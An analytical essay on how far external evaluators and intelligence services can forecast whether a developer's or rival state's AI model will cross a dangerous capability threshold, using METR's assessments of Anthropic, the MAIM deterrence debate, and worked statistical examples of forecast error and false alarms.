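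METR had direct access to Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026, and a little information from Anthropic. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests (METR, 2026). Because the tasks weren't hard enough, METR couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged the results consistent with the existing trend, partly because Anthropic's evidence supported the same conclusion.

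For Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic supplied much more. METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who worked on assessing AI research capabilities. METR also had ten working days to test the model and could read its reasoning. It ran a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task, but could hardly have repeated most of the 212 benchmarks in that time, so its assessment depended on Anthropic's figures being correct and representative. Anthropic could also edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

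METR's closest look at Anthropic took eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. METR saw performance data on released and unreleased models, compute and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. Lorica notes that it still didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, so better access brings an outsider's estimate closer to the developer's but doesn't remove the uncertainty they share.

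Other outsiders got METR's conclusions without most of the supporting evidence, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative. The conclusions still changed some forecasts a lot. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. The member who expected the fastest progress had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. After METR's assessment, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027. They had followed the public evidence closely for years, so a shift that large suggests the public evidence lacked something important.

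A company's public reports can also express more certainty than its private ones. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, but it considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The difference matters because a doubling is one way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research. After reading the private version, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

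### After training and before release

Before the main training run, the developer and the outside analyst both forecast the model's abilities, although the developer has better evidence. Once the run ends, the developer can measure those abilities, while the analyst is still guessing. The developer's advantage then grows as its staff improve the model, discover what it can do and start work on its successor.

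METR recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 9 November, almost seven weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after its main training. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the unreleased model is on trend, a seven-week delay means its horizon is about a third longer than the public trend suggests, and a seven-month delay means it is almost four times as long. The difference is larger if the unreleased model is above the trend, as Mythos Preview was.

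Outsiders sometimes try to identify unreleased models from partial information. METR's assessment of Anthropic included a chart with several unnamed models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of them had the same dates as public models and inferred that they were different versions from the same pretraining. The differences in score equaled about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. Two days later, METR confirmed that one of the two, "Model 3 Early", was the version of Mythos 5.2 it had tested. The inference was reasonable, but it was possible only because Anthropic had allowed METR to publish the scores.

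Published trends lag behind releases as well. METR publishes horizons only for public models, needs at least one to two weeks to test each one, and skips some important releases. In mid-2026 it still had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7. An analyst who treats the latest published horizon as a company's current level is usually looking at a model the company finished months earlier.

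## Placing a rival relative to a dangerous threshold

Suppose a government worries that a rival state's next model will be good enough at hacking to shut down its power grid. It has set a threshold of ability at which it would respond, and it wants to know before the main training run whether the model will cross it. The developer itself has only an uncertain forecast, so a government that stole all of the developer's information would still be uncertain. In the example worked out below, the developer sees a 12% chance of crossing the threshold and an outside analyst sees 22%. Perfect spying would lower the analyst's estimate to 12%.

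### A proposal that depends on watching rivals

The best-known proposal that depends on this kind of knowledge is *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). They expect states to sabotage any project that threatens to give a rival dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could start with covert interference in a training run and escalate to cyberattacks or physical attacks on data centres.

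A state would have to know which projects to attack and when. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to learn this through espionage and through inspections that the threat of sabotage would help it obtain. They also acknowledge that training results are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong.

Several critics have questioned whether states could observe enough to tell how close a rival is to a dangerous threshold. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state can see a nuclear attack coming, but might find it too hard to work out how dangerous a rival's model was, even if the rival developed it in the open. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* makes a similar comparison with the first Soviet atomic bomb. British and American aircraft detected that bomb by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, whereas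 a new AI skill leaves no such trace. Even then, some senior American officials were not convinced until they saw further evidence.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on what spies would look for. Compute, chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but they can mislead. A state might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that it is about to train a very powerful model. It might also miss a better training method because the rival has few chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because the Chinese company had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.

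The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) comes closest to the argument in this section. It points out that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that post-training can add abilities they did not foresee. A foreign government faces the same problems and must also observe the developer from outside.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They prefer to draw the line at a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without human help. A spy could look for this activity without predicting what any model will be able to do, which avoids part of the forecasting problem.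 The line works less well if automation increases gradually, since even a company's own researchers can be unsure how much AI is speeding up their work, as METR found at Anthropic.

### What perfect spying would leave

The argument has three steps:

1. Before training, the developer is uncertain how capable its model will be.
2. A spy who copies every file and overhears every conversation learns, at best, everything the developer knows.
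3. The spy's government is therefore still uncertain, by at least as much as someone who made the best possible use of the developer's evidence.

A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, separates this remaining uncertainty from the part that spying could remove. Variance is a measure of spread, the average squared distance from the expected value, and its square root is the standard deviation. In words, the outsider's variance equals the variance that would remain with the developer's information, plus the variance in what the outsider thinks that information might show. In symbols,

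Var(X | O) = E[Var(X | D) | O] + Var(E[X | D] | O)

X is the model's eventual position relative to the threshold, O is what the outsider knows, and D is what the developer knows. The bar means "given", and E is an expected value. The formula assumes that the developer knows everything the outsider knows. Spying can reduce the second term to zero if the outsider learns everything the developer knows. Only new evidence about the model can reduce the first term, and the most informative evidence doesn't exist before training.

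### A worked example in months

Analysts already describe rivals' positions in months. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy research institute IAPS, cited an estimate that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones. It projected that adversaries could match Claude Opus 4.6 by September 2026 and Mythos Preview by November or sooner. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports a result from Britain's AISI that can be used to check the first date roughly. On 70 tests of narrow hacking skills, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was closest to Opus 4.6, which had come out 4.3 months earlier. That puts the match in June, about three months ahead of the projection, although the projection started from an estimate of general ability, not hacking skill.

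For the example, suppose that the developer's forecast error has a standard deviation of 5 months, as in the earlier calculation of safety margins. Suppose too that the outsider's lack of trial runs, training plans and test scores adds an information gap of 6 months. In other words, if the outsider suddenly saw the developer's evidence, its best estimate would typically move by about 6 months. Variances add, so the outsider's error is

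√(5² + 6²) = √61, or about 7.8 months

Perfect spying would remove a 6-month source of error, but the total error would fall by just over a third, from 7.8 months to 5.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that a model crosses the threshold depends on its expected shortfall divided by the standard deviation of the errors. A model expected to fall 6 months short has about a 12% chance of crossing given the developer's information and 22% given the outsider's. At 12 months short, the chances are about 1% and 6%. The developer's standard deviation of 5 months is a guess, so the table also includes developers that predict much better and much worse, with the information gap fixed at 6 months.

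| Developer's error, in months | Outsider's error, in months | Chance of crossing if expected 6 months short: developer | Same: outsider | Chance of crossing if expected 12 months short: developer | Same: outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.1% | 17% | Almost 0 | 3% |
| 5 | 7.8 | 12% | 22% | 1% | 6% |
| 8 | 10.0 | 23% | 27% | 7% | 12% |

Stealing all of a rival developer's private forecasts before training could nearly settle whether its model will cross the threshold, or only slightly change the odds, depending on how well the developer predicts dangerous skills. Developers have published very little evidence of how accurate these forecasts are.

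### False alarms and missed crossings

A government may want a fixed rule, such as responding whenever a rival model has at least a 20% chance of crossing the threshold. If its analysts placed 1,000 rival models 6 months short of the threshold, about 221 would cross it. The analysts would give every model a 22% chance, so the government would respond to all 1,000, including the 779 that stayed below. With a 25% rule, it would respond to none and miss all 221. A small change in the rule or in the analysts' estimate can switch the government from responding needlessly to missing every crossing.

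If the government also had the developers' evidence, it could separate many of these models into those expected to fall well below the threshold and those expected to come close to it or pass it.

| Rule for responding | Information | False alarms | Missed crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least 20% | Outsider's | 779 | 0 |
| Chance of at least 20% | Developer's | About 197 | About 35 |
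| Chance of at least 25% | Outsider's | 0 | 221 |
| Chance of at least 25% | Developer's | About 157 | About 47 |

Perfect spying would help a lot. But under either rule, the government would still make about 200 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and it couldn't reduce missed crossings without adding false alarms, or the reverse. To keep the chance of a missed crossing to 5% for any single model, it would have to respond to models expected within about 13 months of the threshold, or within about 8 months if it had the developer's evidence. For models at the outer edge of either range, 19 alarms in 20 would be false.

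It would also struggle to learn from experience. If its response stops the training run, nobody finds out whether the model would have crossed the threshold. If it doesn't respond and the model crosses it, the rival may keep the result secret.

### Where outsiders can beat the developer

In the second step of the argument, a spy has no more evidence than the developer, but the developer's staff may not use that evidence well. Suppose their forecasts are 3 months too optimistic on average, on top of the usual 5-month spread. Their typical error is then about 5.8 months. A spy who stole the forecasts and a record of how earlier ones turned out could correct for the 3-month bias and reduce the typical error to 5 months.

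CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a bigger discrepancy when it tested the finished model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, it was closer to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, so it couldn't have picked them to make the model look weak. This is good evidence that outsiders can correct a developer's public claims, but weaker evidence of bias inside the company, because DeepSeek's staff may have known that their published comparison was flattering.

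Outsiders can also know things that the developer doesn't. An intelligence service that has penetrated three companies might learn that a new training method worked better than expected at two of them, while the third still has to guess how well it will work. The service can then make a smaller error than the third developer. If the 5-month error came from a 3-month error shared by the whole industry and a 4-month error specific to the company (3² + 4² = 5²), an outsider who also had the developer's evidence and could remove the shared error completely would be left with a 4-month error. That one-month improvement would require successful spying on several companies.

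### After the model exists

The developer's uncertainty falls sharply once it has trained and tested the model. For example, Epoch AI's 90% ranges for the leads of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in exploit development correspond to standard deviations of about 3 months and just over 1 month, respectively. With a standard deviation of 3 months, a developer whose model tests 6 months short of a threshold would estimate about a 2% chance that the model had actually crossed it, compared with 12% before training. Anyone who could run the same tests would reach about the same estimate.

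The quality and choice of tests still matter. CAISI's preliminary estimate of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, had a wider margin of error than its estimates for other models because it came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a contest for building websites and other user interfaces, which upset policymakers who had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. But building interfaces is quite different from breaking into a network, so the result alone was little evidence of where Kimi K3 stood relative to any dangerous threshold.

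A spy can also test an early version of a model instead of the final one. The early version of Mythos Preview was only about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, so a government that had stolen it and tested it perfectly would have underestimated the final version by about four months of progress.

### A vague threshold

So far we have treated the threshold as a fixed point, but governments haven't agreed on one. Hendrycks and colleagues list highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research as critical capabilities, but each covers a range of abilities. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr sees no obvious threshold because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Donald Trump said after meeting China's president in November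 2026 that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's account of the meeting added little detail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a line doesn't have to be precise to influence a rival. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive. Even if a vague line can influence a rival, analysts need to know where the line is to tell officials whether a model will cross it. If officials' views of the threshold differ with a standard deviation of 4 months, a model expected to fall 6 months short of their average view has a 17% chance of crossing on the developer's information, up from 12%, and a 25% chance on the outsider's, up from 22%. Spying on the rival can't reduce this added uncertainty, because it comes from the government's own policy. Officials could reduce it by naming a test and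 a score, but the test might fail to capture the danger.

### Errors that aren't bell-shaped

The record of nuclear tests such as Castle Bravo is a reason to doubt that forecast errors follow a normal distribution. Suppose instead that one model in ten comes with a much larger error, with a standard deviation of 12 months, while the other nine are easier to forecast than before. If the overall standard deviation is still 5 months, the error for those nine must be about 3.4. The chances on the developer's information change like this:

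| Expected distance below the threshold | Chance of crossing, normal errors | Chance of crossing, with occasional large surprises |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12% | 7% |
| 12 months | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 20 months | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 200 |

The risk is lower than the normal distribution implies when a rival is close to the threshold, because most forecasts are now better, but much higher when the rival is far below it. A government that feels safe because a rival is 20 months away is relying heavily on the shape of the distribution, and too few forecasts have been recorded to establish that shape.

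### When an honest assurance is wrong

A rival government might promise that its next model will stay below the threshold. It could be lying, since a state that fears sabotage has a reason to understate its progress. AI Frontiers expects states to use disinformation for this purpose. The government could also be sincere but wrong. If its developer expects the model to fall 6 months short of the threshold, there is a 12% chance that the model will reach it anyway. Over five such models with independent errors, the chance of at least one false promise is about 46%.

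If a developer promises that a model will stay below the threshold and it doesn't, it is hard to tell whether the developer lied or made a mistake. A dated copy of the developer's internal forecast would help, provided that the developer wrote it before training and someone outside the company kept it. A promise would also be more useful with a probability, such as "We expect to stay below the threshold, with about a 12% chance that we won't." That is less reassuring than a flat denial, but it helps the other government prepare for the possibility that the model crosses the threshold.

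### What to collect and how to report it

These figures suggest that a government should value test results more than plans. Stealing every plan and forecast before training would cut the outsider's error from 7.8 months to 5, while a good set of tests on the finished model might cut it to about 3. Plans still help analysts know when to look, and they are available earlier, which matters if a response takes months to prepare. Tests of partly trained models are a compromise, as long as analysts remember that the developer will keep improving the models.

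For verifying agreements between states, Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Inspectors can use these checks to tell whether a state is keeping to a compute limit, but not what a model trained within that limit will be able to do. An agreement about dangerous skills would have to cover tests of those skills and the conditions for running them.

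CAISI's work on DeepSeek V4 Pro is a reasonable example of how to check such results. CAISI first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure it was running the model correctly, then added private tests that DeepSeek couldn't have prepared for. It could do this because DeepSeek had made the model publicly downloadable. A state would be much less willing to give a rival access to a secret model, especially since that access may also help the rival copy the model or learn how it works.

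*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats reliable monitoring as more powerful than this. In its mathematical model of an AI race, a country no longer has to worry about being overtaken for a long period if it can confirm that its rival will be unable to deploy human-level AI during that time. But confirming this requires a forecast, and monitoring can make that forecast only as good as the rival's own. The result is most plausible when the rival is far behind. If the rival is 24 months short of the threshold, the outsider in the worked example would see only about a 0.1% chance of the rival crossing it, at least with normally distributed errors. If the rival is 6 months short, no amount of monitoring before training would justify the same confidence.

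Analysts should therefore give their estimates as ranges. "Six months below the threshold" sounds like a measurement, and an official could easily take it to mean that the model will stay below. With the error assumed here, the 80% range runs from 16 months below the threshold to 4 months above it. Reporting how much of that uncertainty better intelligence could remove would also help. Even with the developer's evidence, and the same central estimate, the range would run from about 12 months below to slightly above. Officials would then know that, even if they wait for better intelligence, they might still be unsure when the training run begins whether the model will cross the threshold.
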